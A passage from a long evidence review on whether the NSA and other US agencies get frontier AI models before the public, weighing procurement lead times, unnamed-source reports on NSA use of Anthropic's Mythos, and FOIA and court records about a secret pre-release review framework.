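The Microsoft date comes from *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (Microsoft, 2026). AWS (2026) reported the arrival of Opus 4.8 in a newsletter covering the second half of June. The public had the model by 9 June, because Anthropic was then using it to answer requests that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked.

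Which version the government gets matters as well as when it gets it. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, and OpenAI intends the strongest, Sol, for cybersecurity work. Amazon's government customers got only the other two, Terra and Luna, in August. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes Terra as performing at the level of GPT-5.5, the previous model. So these customers got a cheaper model a month or two late, and it was no better than the one the public had used in the spring.

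AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced on 25 June that OpenAI's GPT models had FedRAMP High and Impact Level 4 and 5 approval in the same cloud, so a missing approval may not have caused the delay. If so, some other step, perhaps a review of each new model or a shortage of chips, must have taken up the following weeks.

Classified networks have usually been slower. Los Alamos had the weights of o3 in May 2025 but did not announce that the model was running until August. Microsoft spent 18 months putting GPT-4 in its top secret cloud, but this is a less exact measure of the delay because some of that work may have come before GPT-4's release. At its fastest, the CIA has had models seven to ten days after release, so a wait of months is not inevitable.

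Agencies also don't always start using a model as soon as it becomes available to them. The Department of Health and Human Services bought ChatGPT through the government-wide discount scheme, but its staff got GPT-5.6 only in late July, about two or three weeks after OpenAI made it available to agencies. An intelligence agency with stricter rules could easily take longer.

### Special arrangements

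Every lead time in the table is negative, but the way companies announce products makes a positive one very unlikely. Microsoft would hardly advertise GPT-5.6 to federal customers before OpenAI released it to the public. If the NSA got a model early under a private agreement, that model would not appear in such an announcement, or would appear only when ordinary agencies got it too.

The table could miss early agency access to GPT-5.6. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June, and The Next Web reported that the administration approved the public launch after a federal review. If an agency's staff used the model on the first day of that limited release, their lead time was 13 days. Federal customers using the ordinary service got it one day after the public, a lead time of minus one day. The same agency could have had both lead times.

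How long the health department waits for ChatGPT does not show whether intelligence agencies get early access through special arrangements, which is the question in claims 3, 4 and 5. A small NSA team with early access would leave the contract databases and the table of lead times unchanged, so these records are almost no evidence against such a team.

Procurement and contract records are not evidence that the NSA gets models early, because they would look the same if it waited like everyone else. They do rule out the broader claim that new models routinely reach government offices before the public. Ordinary agencies plainly get them after the public, and the limited evidence on the CIA's and NSA's main classified networks suggests the same is true there. So a claim that an intelligence agency had a model early needs evidence of a separate arrangement, beyond an ordinary contract between,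 for example, the NSA and OpenAI.

A special arrangement for early access would probably still produce paperwork. The agency would have to agree terms with the developer, and if the model ran on a classified cloud, somebody would have to pay for the computing. These records may be secret, but the agency's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees could ask for them. A dated delivery record or an access log would show whether the agency had the model before its public release, which the public databases cannot settle.

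## News reports from unnamed sources

Almost all the evidence that an intelligence agency had a special arrangement of this kind comes from unnamed sources. From April 2026 on, several news organisations reported that the NSA was using Mythos, the Anthropic model that ordinary customers could not buy. These reports are the best evidence for claim 3, but they vary a good deal in quality, and retellings often overstated them.

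### How to judge an unnamed source

A reporter normally knows who an unnamed source is. Readers don't, so they have to go by other signs.

A second source makes a report much more reliable only if the two sources learned the fact separately. Suppose a newspaper reports that the NSA is using Larkfield's L4, citing two people who are each wrong about such things one time in five. The chance that both are wrong is about one in 25 if each saw it firsthand, but still one in five if both heard it from the same colleague.

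Retellings of a news story add no new sources. Reuters repeated the first Axios story about the NSA and Mythos but warned that it could not immediately verify it (The Indian Express, *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist*). Someone who read the story in Axios, Reuters and Newsmax had still heard only from Axios's sources. Retellings can also change a claim. Axios had one source for wider use of Mythos within "the department", meaning the Defense Department. Newsmax's version, *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026), changed this to wider use within the "intelligence community", which would include the CIA.

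Many people had a reason to leak the story that the NSA, the Pentagon's own spy agency, relied on Mythos. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in open dispute, and the story helped Anthropic, embarrassed the defence secretary and strengthened NSA officials who wanted to keep the model. People leak true stories for such reasons too, so a motive justifies caution but not disbelief. An account deserves more trust when it hurts the source's own side.

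A report from unnamed sources is more credible when it includes precise details, because someone could prove them wrong. Larkfield could check a report that six of its engineers work inside the NSA, but a report that the NSA watches new models more closely than people think is too vague to refute. Later confirmation adds the most credibility, especially if it comes from a document or from someone who would have preferred to deny the story.

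### Mythos Preview at the NSA

Axios published the first report on 19 April 2026, twelve days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Two sources said the NSA was using the model. Only one source said it was being used more widely in the department, and only one said the NSA was among the roughly 40 organisations, most of them unnamed, to which Anthropic had given access. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not respond.

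At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security, so it had a reason to deny the story if it was false. Its refusal to comment is therefore slightly stronger evidence for the story than usual, though officials routinely decline to discuss what the NSA uses.

Axios did not know what the NSA was doing with Mythos Preview. Most other organisations were using it to scan their own systems for flaws, and the NSA may have been doing the same. That would still be mission use, since protecting government networks is one of the NSA's two jobs.

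Bloomberg gave more detail on 30 April, reporting that the NSA was using Mythos to find vulnerabilities in Microsoft's software, according to Digital Today. Both Washington and foreign ministries use that software, so finding a flaw could help the NSA protect US systems or spy on foreign ones. Microsoft, one of the Glasswing partners, said it was also using Mythos to find and patch flaws in its products, so the NSA was not alone in using the model for this purpose.

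If the NSA was using Mythos Preview by 19 April, it had a model of that class at least 51 days before the public got Fable 5, and its lead in hacking lasted longer because of Fable 5's safeguards.

Access within the government seems to have been improvised. Axios reported on 21 April that CISA did not have the model, although more than 40 companies and organisations did. Later that month, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) described a "patchwork" of agencies with access, including the NSA and CAISI, while the White House was still negotiating for more access. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal agencies were still pressing for Anthropic's tools on 10 June.

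### British intelligence and the AI Security Institute

Axios's April scoop also said that the NSA's British counterparts "have said they have access" to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute. Axios quoted nobody for this claim and did not say when or to whom they had said it. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* dropped "have said" and credited Axios with reporting that Britain's intelligence services have access.

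The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the institute's staff ran the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and on simulated attacks with many steps. This is solid support for half of the claim, that a British government body had Mythos Preview. The link from the institute to GCHQ is doubtful.

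That link is plausible. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a partnership between GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and the institute's parent, the science department, to explore how frontier models can help defend government networks. The paper cites Claude Mythos as one of the models that brought a "step-change" in hacking ability. The centre's staff had a reason to want the model, and their partners could get it. But "access through the institute" could mean that GCHQ specialists used Mythos Preview themselves, or only that they read the institute's results.

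ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic withheld the model from the institute in September, making it the first of the company's models not to undergo the institute's pre-release testing. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

### The June reports on hacking and red-teaming

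In the first week of June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only customised the model and set it up.

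Anthropic, the NSA or any of the engineers could contradict this detail, which counts in the story's favour. But the story's most important sentence is only about what Mythos would be good for. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* went further in its headline, which describes operations already under way against China and Iran. The engineers' presence doesn't establish that, because a company could station engineers at an agency for months before anyone used its model on a real target.

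The next claim came from a named source but was less reliable. On 11 June Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command. The Economist printed the quotation on 14 June. About a week later it spread on social media as a story that Anthropic's model had hacked the NSA, according to *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* in Tom's Hardware.

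On 21 June The Economist's defence editor posted a correction, saying a US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd and that the NSA's red teams had been using Mythos in an authorised exercise on internal networks. Two days later an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a similar account, carried in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies through Project Glasswing, and that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) also distinguished between finding a flaw and exploiting it.

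The two officials may have been the same person. Both spoke within days of the viral story and wanted to calm it down, so they may have understated what the model achieved. But they had no such reason to invent the exercise. Admitting that secret government systems had flaws was embarrassing, and an official who only wanted to reassure people could have denied that the NSA was using Mythos at all. The correction is therefore better evidence that the NSA used Mythos than the original quotation is.

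In the exercise that the accounts call a test, the red teams were testing the government's networks. Looking for holes in the government's own systems is part of the NSA's defensive work, so this was mission use rather than test access, even if the agency was also learning how good the model was.

In late June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, a Nextgov story carried by its sister site Defense One, cited two people familiar with the matter. One said that some NSA analysts had been told on Friday that they would lose access to Mythos. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The loss of access resulted from the export control order of 12 June.

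This story supports the April one without repeating it, because people can lose access to a model only if they had it. It also mentions analysts, whereas the other June accounts mentioned red teams. The story fits what was already known, since The New York Times also reported the loss of access and the withdrawal of the two models was public.

The story refers to the correction of 21 June, so the "Friday" of the notice was probably 19 June, a week after Anthropic said it had disabled both models for all its customers. The notice may have been late, or some analysts may have kept Mythos 5 for an extra week through separate access. Nothing in the story suggests that they had it before 9 June, when Anthropic gave it to other trusted partners.

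### The New York Times account of August

In mid-August the Times published the fullest description of what the NSA was doing, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials said the Pentagon, despite its ban on Anthropic, was letting the NSA use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

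The sources were current and former officials, some described by rank. Senior NSA officials had argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. A recently departed senior official said giving the model up would have been "unilateral disarmament". People who want to keep a tool tend to praise it, so these remarks are better evidence that the NSA had Mythos than that it worked well.

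The Times described the foreign side of the work in two ways. In one passage, tests of Mythos were under way to "gauge its potential" for hacking into highly protected foreign networks, and the NSA could run such tests on a replica in a laboratory. In the other, the agency was looking for weaknesses in those networks, which sounds like work on the real ones. Defense One's summary of the story on 27 August used wording closer to the first. If the second is right, the NSA has used Mythos for espionage, or at least to prepare for it. Neither passage reports that the model has broken into anything.

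"Experimental" may describe the work, or it may be the label under which the NSA could keep a product that the rest of the department had to remove. Even if the NSA has the tool only on trial, a team can still use it for real work.

The same article also contains evidence against early access. A Pentagon official, also unnamed, defended the military's speed by saying that it had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That would put the military up to four days behind the public.

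### The Axios report of 6 December

VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, wrote on 6 December that the NSA "scrutinizes — and occasionally slows — unreleased models more thoroughly than publicly known". He had split the week between Washington and San Francisco and picked up what he called illuminating insight. He cites no source for the claim, not even an unnamed official, and gives no model, date or example.

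VandeHei's claim does badly on most of the tests. Readers can't tell how many sources it has or whether they work for the government or the developers, and it is too vague to disprove. In its favor, VandeHei's reputation is at stake, and he plainly had good access, since he knew a lot about private talks between the companies and the government. But he also writes that the NSA is the only federal agency capable of red-teaming top models, which is hard to reconcile with CAISI's 40 evaluations.

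If the sentence is true, it supports claim 2. An agency that scrutinises unreleased models is taking part in testing them, unless it only reads what CAISI and the companies send. The sentence does not support claim 3, because an agency can examine and delay a model without using it for anything else.

VandeHei also writes that "the administration has rejected or pulled back several models". A forum post the same day, interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gave as its main takeaway that the NSA had privately done this, but VandeHei did not write that. The difference matters because the administration can stop a model that no intelligence agency has had access to. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, came from the Commerce Department and followed a report from Amazon.

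VandeHei may have had those two models in mind, and perhaps also GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back at the government's request. If he meant only these, his sentence adds nothing new. But he also writes that officials keep this heavier regulation secret, and no publicly known case fits the word "rejected" well. So there are probably other cases, though outsiders can't say which models they involved or who examined them.

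### The cryptography warning

Most of VandeHei's story is about encryption. Much internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve, such as finding which two large prime numbers multiply to give a known number. Anyone who found a quick way to solve one of these problems could read the traffic it protects.

During 2026 at least three developers told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress on this kind of mathematics than expected. VandeHei names Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. They had not broken any encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The private talks went back to the summer. The news alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that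 China might steal the research and use it to break encryption.

At the start of December the NSA publicly warned organisations to upgrade their encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected, and then issued specific guidelines for companies. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies added that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The White House circulated the statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential.

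This part of the story has better support than the sentence about scrutiny. The joint statement confirms the discoveries, and the NSA's warning is public. The private talks and the request to pause still rest on VandeHei's unnamed sources. The companies had some stake in that account because it shows them behaving responsibly.

The NSA therefore learned of something important at least ten weeks before the public did, but getting early information is different from getting early access to a model. Suppose Larkfield's researchers use L5 inside the company to find a shortcut through a problem that protects bank transfers, and they explain it to the NSA. The agency's mathematicians can check each step by hand and learn that the banks need new encryption. But they can't use L5 to check whether the same trick works on a Russian military cipher unless they get access to the model or ask Larkfield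 to do it for them.

The request to pause supports the same conclusion. Officials had to ask the companies to stop because the companies were doing the research on their own machines. The NSA may have had some of the same models for review, since developers were submitting models to the government by September, but the episode could have happened even if it didn't.

It is also slight evidence against claim 5. If the NSA were secretly using a stronger model for codebreaking, the companies' progress should have surprised it less. But the agency might have already known of the weaknesses and been alarmed that others had found them.

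### How far the reports support claims 3, 4 and 5

The table applies the tests to the main stories. It leaves out the sources' motives because they were much the same throughout. Nearly everyone who talked had a stake in the fight over Anthropic or in the NSA's role.

| Story | Sources for the main claim | Detail that could be proved wrong | Later support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 19 April | Two | The NSA was one of about 40 organisations with access | Three separate reports in June |
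| Financial Times, early June | Two | About six Anthropic engineers worked inside the NSA | For foreign targets, the Times in August |
| Associated Press, 23 June | One official | The exercise ran through Project Glasswing | None since, but it fits The Economist's correction |
| Nextgov, late June | Two | The NSA told some analysts on a Friday that they would lose Mythos | The Times also reported the loss |
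| New York Times, August | Several current and former officials | The NSA was looking at the networks of four named countries | None on the record |
| Axios, 6 December | None given | The administration rejected or pulled back "several" models | Possibly the June withdrawal |

Claim 3 is very likely true. The same few people could have talked to several of these reporters, so their sources may not all be independent. But the stories describe different events, such as searching Microsoft's code, attacking the government's own networks and losing access in June, and all of these make sense only if the NSA had Mythos. If all the stories were wrong, several newsrooms would have to have been misled separately, and the officials who corrected Warner would have to have invented an embarrassing exercise.

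The evidence is strongest for defensive work. Accounts from the Times's officials and the Financial Times's two sources make it probable that the NSA has also looked for weaknesses in foreign networks. No report establishes that it has used Mythos to break into a foreign network.

These reports give Claim 4 much less support, because it requires early access to be routine. Every detailed report of NSA use concerns one family of models from one developer. In late April OpenAI was offering government offices its competing GPT-5.4-Cyber, but Axios did not report that an intelligence agency had accepted it. Even for Mythos Preview, no report says the NSA got the model before the companies that had it by March. The Gemini model that the Pentagon was proud of reached it four days after release, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that national security agencies get every model first.

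The reports support claim 5 even less, since they all concern Mythos, which the public already knew about. Nextgov's story is slight evidence against the claim, because if the NSA had held its own copy of a stronger model, losing Mythos 5 would have mattered less and officials would have had less reason to fight for it. VandeHei mentions that some of the agency's best tools have long been highly classified, but he is writing about hacking and codebreaking in general, not AI models. The Financial Times's report that Anthropic's engineers were adapting Mythos for the NSA comes closest to supporting the claim. An adapted version might break into networks better than the one Anthropic described in April, but none of the sources said that it did.

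## Freedom of information requests and court records

Unnamed officials have described what the NSA did with Mythos, but readers can't check their accounts against emails, agreements or access logs. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for such records and sue if the agency refuses. One lawsuit over Executive Order 14409's framework has produced useful evidence, although the government withheld the framework and every message it listed about who could use models early.

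### How the act works

Under the Freedom of Information Act, a requester describes the records they want, and the agency normally has 20 working days to respond. It searches its files, withholds what the law allows, and releases the rest. The act covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to files held by OpenAI, Anthropic, Congress, or the National Security Council, which advises the president. Someone who wants to know when the NSA first used Larkfield's L4 has to request the records from the NSA or another agency that might have copies.

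The act has nine exemptions, of which four matter here:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the government, such as a company's customer list.
- Exemption 5 covers privileged communications, including legal advice, discussions that lead up to a decision, and confidential advice to the president.

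An exempt record may still contain harmless passages, and the agency must release any that it can reasonably separate from the rest.

Exemption 3 gives intelligence agencies unusually strong protection. Under the National Security Agency Act of 1959, no law can force the NSA to disclose its functions or any information about its activities. The NSA doesn't have to show that the information is classified or that its release would do harm. The CIA has its own statute covering its organisation and staff, and it can exclude many operational files from searches. Both agencies can also rely on a law that protects "intelligence sources and methods". In a 2025 ruling, summarised in the Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI*, a federal court in Washington found that Exemptions 1 and 3 both depended, in that case, on whether disclosure would improperly reveal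 intelligence activities, sources or methods. The date on which the NSA began using a hacking model would probably fall under all three.

If a requester sues, the agency has to justify what it withheld. It usually does so with a Vaughn index (named after a 1973 case), which describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. A judge can read a record in private before deciding whether to order its release.

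Sometimes an agency refuses to say whether it has any records to list. Suppose a journalist asks the NSA for every document showing when it first had access to L4. The NSA could reply that it can neither confirm nor deny that such documents exist. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. To keep the secret, the NSA has to give the same reply whether or not it had L4. If it answered "no records" for every model it had never had access to, refusing to answer about L4 would reveal that it had access to L4. A Glomar response is therefore not evidence of early access.

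An agency can't give this reply about something the government has already acknowledged, but courts require the acknowledgement to be official and specific. An unnamed official told the Associated Press about the NSA's Mythos exercise, but an anonymous account doesn't count as official. Tim Kosiba spoke on the record about wanting "all the models" but didn't identify any of them, so his statement wouldn't help the journalist much either.

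### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

On 7 August 2026, four days after a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, and the names of the companies that had joined or been invited. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse through which companies and the government coordinate fixes for software flaws.

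Protect Democracy also asked the offices to expedite the request, which required them to decide within ten days whether to do so. Only ONCD addressed the substance in that time, writing that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". That may have been true. ONCD's *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (March 2026) contains the first FOIA rules the office ever proposed, so it had little experience with such requests.

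Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three days before the ordinary 20-day deadline, mainly because the offices had not agreed to expedite its requests. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asked the court to order the release of records and a Vaughn index by 30 September, arguing that new models were going through the secret review every few weeks, so the records would soon be out of date.

The science office then sent 132 pages surprisingly quickly. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes screenshots of the first 20, which are mostly covered by grey boxes. The legible parts show that Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. Their involvement is unsurprising, and Marcus found almost nothing else.

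In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms companies had received for GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the "trusted partners", and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It did not ask in either the original or the narrowed request which agencies had tested or used a model.

ONCD answered for all four offices on 30 October. It found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

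### What the index shows

Protect Democracy posted the letter and its Vaughn index online. Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI disputes, gives the fullest account of them in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The table lists the figures from that account.

| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
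| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The first entry confirms that the framework exists as a finished document. Until then, the public knew of it only from unnamed officials and people at a private meeting. It is dated one day before the order's deadline, so the White House official who said it was done on time was probably right. It is only seven pages long, which leaves little room for precise definitions and fits the complaints from Axios's sources that the text was vague about which models it covers.

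The 28 messages are more informative. The government described them as emails, plus one letter from the Commerce Department, that told AI labs which trusted partners it had cleared to use a covered model before its release. It justified the secrecy by explaining that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received for national security purposes. From this description, the procedure seems to have worked like this:

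1. A developer sends ONCD a list of customers that might get the model early.
2. Officials decide which of them may have it.
3. ONCD, or in one case Commerce, writes back with the names.

This supports Axios's report that the government had approved the companies in the GPT-5.6 preview, a point that OpenAI's launch post had left vague.

The dates show that the process was running before the framework was final. The earliest message is from 25 June, 36 days before the framework's date. Its subject isn't public. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), on 26 June Anthropic could again offer Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6. The first message probably concerned one of these two models. The Commerce letter may well have been about Mythos 5, since Commerce had imposed the export controls on it, but this is a guess.

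The government's description of the June messages refers to access to a "covered model", but the classified threshold for such models was not due until 1 August. Officials may have been using an early version of the test in June, or whoever wrote the index in October may have used the later term for earlier emails.

The messages continued until 17 September, an average of one every three days, which looks like a regular procedure rather than an emergency measure for one week in June. The 28 messages average under two pages each, so they could be batches of names for only three or four models.

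The draft executive order dates from between 21 May, when Trump called off the signing, and 2 June, when he signed the final version. The government said the draft included a discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and cited it as the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If the search was thorough, the four offices had no separate legal memorandum on either programme, or none they thought the request covered.

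### What the index leaves open about the agencies

The NSA is not a defendant, so nobody searched its files for this case. If an NSA team used GPT-5.6 on 20 June, six days before the first outside companies got it, the agreement and access logs would be at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, and the index would be the same as if no one at the NSA had used the model until July.

Even the four offices that searched may hold relevant records that the index omits. An email between ONCD and the NSA about testing GPT-5.6 would fall outside the narrowed request unless it also identified trusted partners, so the lack of such an email in the index is not evidence that none exists.

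The index only slightly supports claim 1. The government was clearly involved before these models came out, but officials can approve a list of customers without using the model.

An intelligence agency could be one of the trusted partners. The names came from customer lists, federal agencies are customers, and the NSA reportedly used Mythos through Project Glasswing. The government's reliance on Exemption 4 suggests that most of the names are private companies, but it doesn't rule out a public body. If a court made the government release the names and the NSA was among them, that would be the first official record of an intelligence agency getting a particular model early. If the NSA wasn't among them, it might still have had the model early, because the order gives the federal government access separately from the partners.

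The messages make claim 4 somewhat harder to prove. They show that organisations outside the government were getting covered models before the public, apparently routinely, so for claim 4 to be true, the NSA must have got each model before those organisations did.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner 2026), published by Lawfare in October, listed things that outsiders still did not know about the framework, including which models it covers, who has seen the text, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The index provides none of this information and lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE. The clearinghouse may have no written terms, or the terms may be held by Homeland Security or the Pentagon, which helped launch it but are not defendants.

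### The claim that the framework is secret

The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which applies only to classified information. This is hard to reconcile with Executive Order 14409, which classifies only the benchmarking process, or with the White House official's remark on 3 August implying that the framework was unclassified. Officials showed the framework to company staff the day after that remark.

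Protect Democracy used these facts to argue that it wanted only the unclassified procedure, not the benchmark or the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who is outside the case, made the same distinction, telling Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed his own FOIA request for the text.

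The government could be right for several reasons. The framework might quote parts of the classified threshold, and those passages would be properly secret. But the government claims that it can't separate and release even one passage of the seven pages, and it is hard to see how releasing a section title or the length of the review period would endanger anyone. The official may also have been imprecise. Or the government may have classified the document later, which its rules have long allowed even after someone requests a document, if a senior official approves.

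The letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The usual standard for top secret information is "exceptionally grave damage", so the government seems to be claiming a high classification for a text it had shown to companies in August. Perhaps everyone at that meeting had a security clearance. The reported ban on scanning or photographing the document suggests officials wanted to control it, but the normal rules for top secret papers are much stricter.

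The Exemption 3 claim is also open to challenge. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. A framework that officials wrote and gave to companies doesn't obviously fit that description. Bot Mutiny's account of the letter doesn't mention the statutes protecting the NSA or intelligence sources and methods. If the framework described secret NSA work in detail, the government would have had good reason to cite them. The omission is only faint evidence that the framework contains no such detail, because lawyers often cite only the grounds they think sufficient.

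Exemption 5 may be the government's best argument. The letter claims the presidential communications privilege as well as the ordinary privileges for legal advice and internal deliberation. Courts have treated the presidential privilege as harder to overcome, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. In another case this autumn, over a legal memo on boat strikes, a judge rejected the two ordinary claims but was still considering the presidential one. Protect Democracy could reply that a final set of rules isn't advice, and that the government gave up any confidentiality by showing the rules to outsiders.

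Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds when it published its account on 6 November. Whatever a judge decides, the secrecy is weak evidence of whether intelligence agencies get models early. The White House had refused to publish the framework even while an official was calling it unclassified, so it evidently had reasons for secrecy beyond protecting intelligence work.

### The ACLU's suit for NSA records

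The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has sued the NSA for records on its use of AI. In March 2024 the ACLU had requested these records from the NSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's inspector general. The request covered an October 2022 report by inspectors general, the NSA's AI roadmaps, studies and inventories from 2023 onward, and assessments of the risks to Americans' privacy. FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit* noted that intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories of their AI. A request like this is therefore one of the few ways to get the NSA's inventory.

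The NSA refused to expedite the request and rejected an appeal four weeks later. When the ACLU sued on 25 April 2024, none of the three agencies had released any records, according to the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024). The ACLU's case page (2024), last updated in May 2024, lists the suit as ongoing.

The complaint is useful because it collects what officials had already revealed in speeches and press notices. By September 2023 the NSA had completed an AI roadmap and a 60-day study of how generative AI, such as ChatGPT, would affect the agency, neither of which the public had seen. A 2022 defence law had also required a roadmap identifying AI systems already "deployed, adopted, and acquired", along with prototypes. A dated list of these systems could show which models an agency had and when.

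The records at issue in the suit date from 2023, so they can't show whether the NSA got Mythos in 2026. At best, an early inventory might show whether the agency had GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. That would be evidence on whether early access is a long-standing practice, but from only one case.

The complaint also alleges that the inspectors general found basic gaps in how the NSA tracks its AI. If the agency's list was incomplete in 2022 and nobody has fixed it since, an honest search of its files could miss a model that one of its teams was using.

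### Sworn statements in court

Lawsuits can also produce sworn declarations. Knowingly lying in one is perjury, which gives a declaration an advantage over a remark to a reporter. But witnesses can normally swear only to what they know firsthand. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026) is based on her personal knowledge and Protect Democracy's records. As a lawyer there, she is a good witness to what the organisation requested and how the offices replied, but she has no firsthand knowledge of who used GPT-5.6.

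Five other people, including California state senator Josh Becker, submitted declarations for Protect Democracy, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The declarations explain why lawmakers, businesses and independent evaluators need the framework quickly, but they don't provide evidence about agencies' access to models.

Unsworn statements in a court filing deserve less trust than their setting suggests. Protect Democracy's legal memorandum describes the framework's contents, but its source is Axios, so it adds no independent support. It also misstates one detail, describing the review as restricting access by company employees when Axios had reported a limit on government employees.

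Anthropic's litigation with the Defense Department is a better place to look for firsthand testimony. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the designation threatened to shut the company's products out of defence contracting and put hundreds of millions of dollars in contracts at risk. Anthropic sued in California and Washington. It won in California in August 2026, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a related designation by two votes to one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

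Some potential witnesses in this dispute, such as an Anthropic manager who delivered Claude to a classified network or the official who received it, could say exactly which version arrived and when. But the courts are deciding whether the designations were lawful, which doesn't depend on delivery dates, so lawyers on either side would have little reason to include them in a declaration. The government could also ask the court to seal any dates that were classified. The main news stories about the NSA's use of Mythos cite unnamed people, not declarations from this case.

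The dispute has still produced some evidence of the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a senior official conceded early in 2026 that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. The official was not under oath, but the admission is more credible because it weakened the Pentagon's position. It shows that the department relied heavily on Claude, but not that the department had any version early, since Anthropic had announced its models for classified work the year before.

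At the time, the Pentagon was still negotiating to bring other developers into its classified systems. This counts against claim 4 for the period before 2026, because if rival companies' models were not yet on those systems, the NSA could not have routinely used each new model there before everyone else. It might still have had some of them through the developers' own services.

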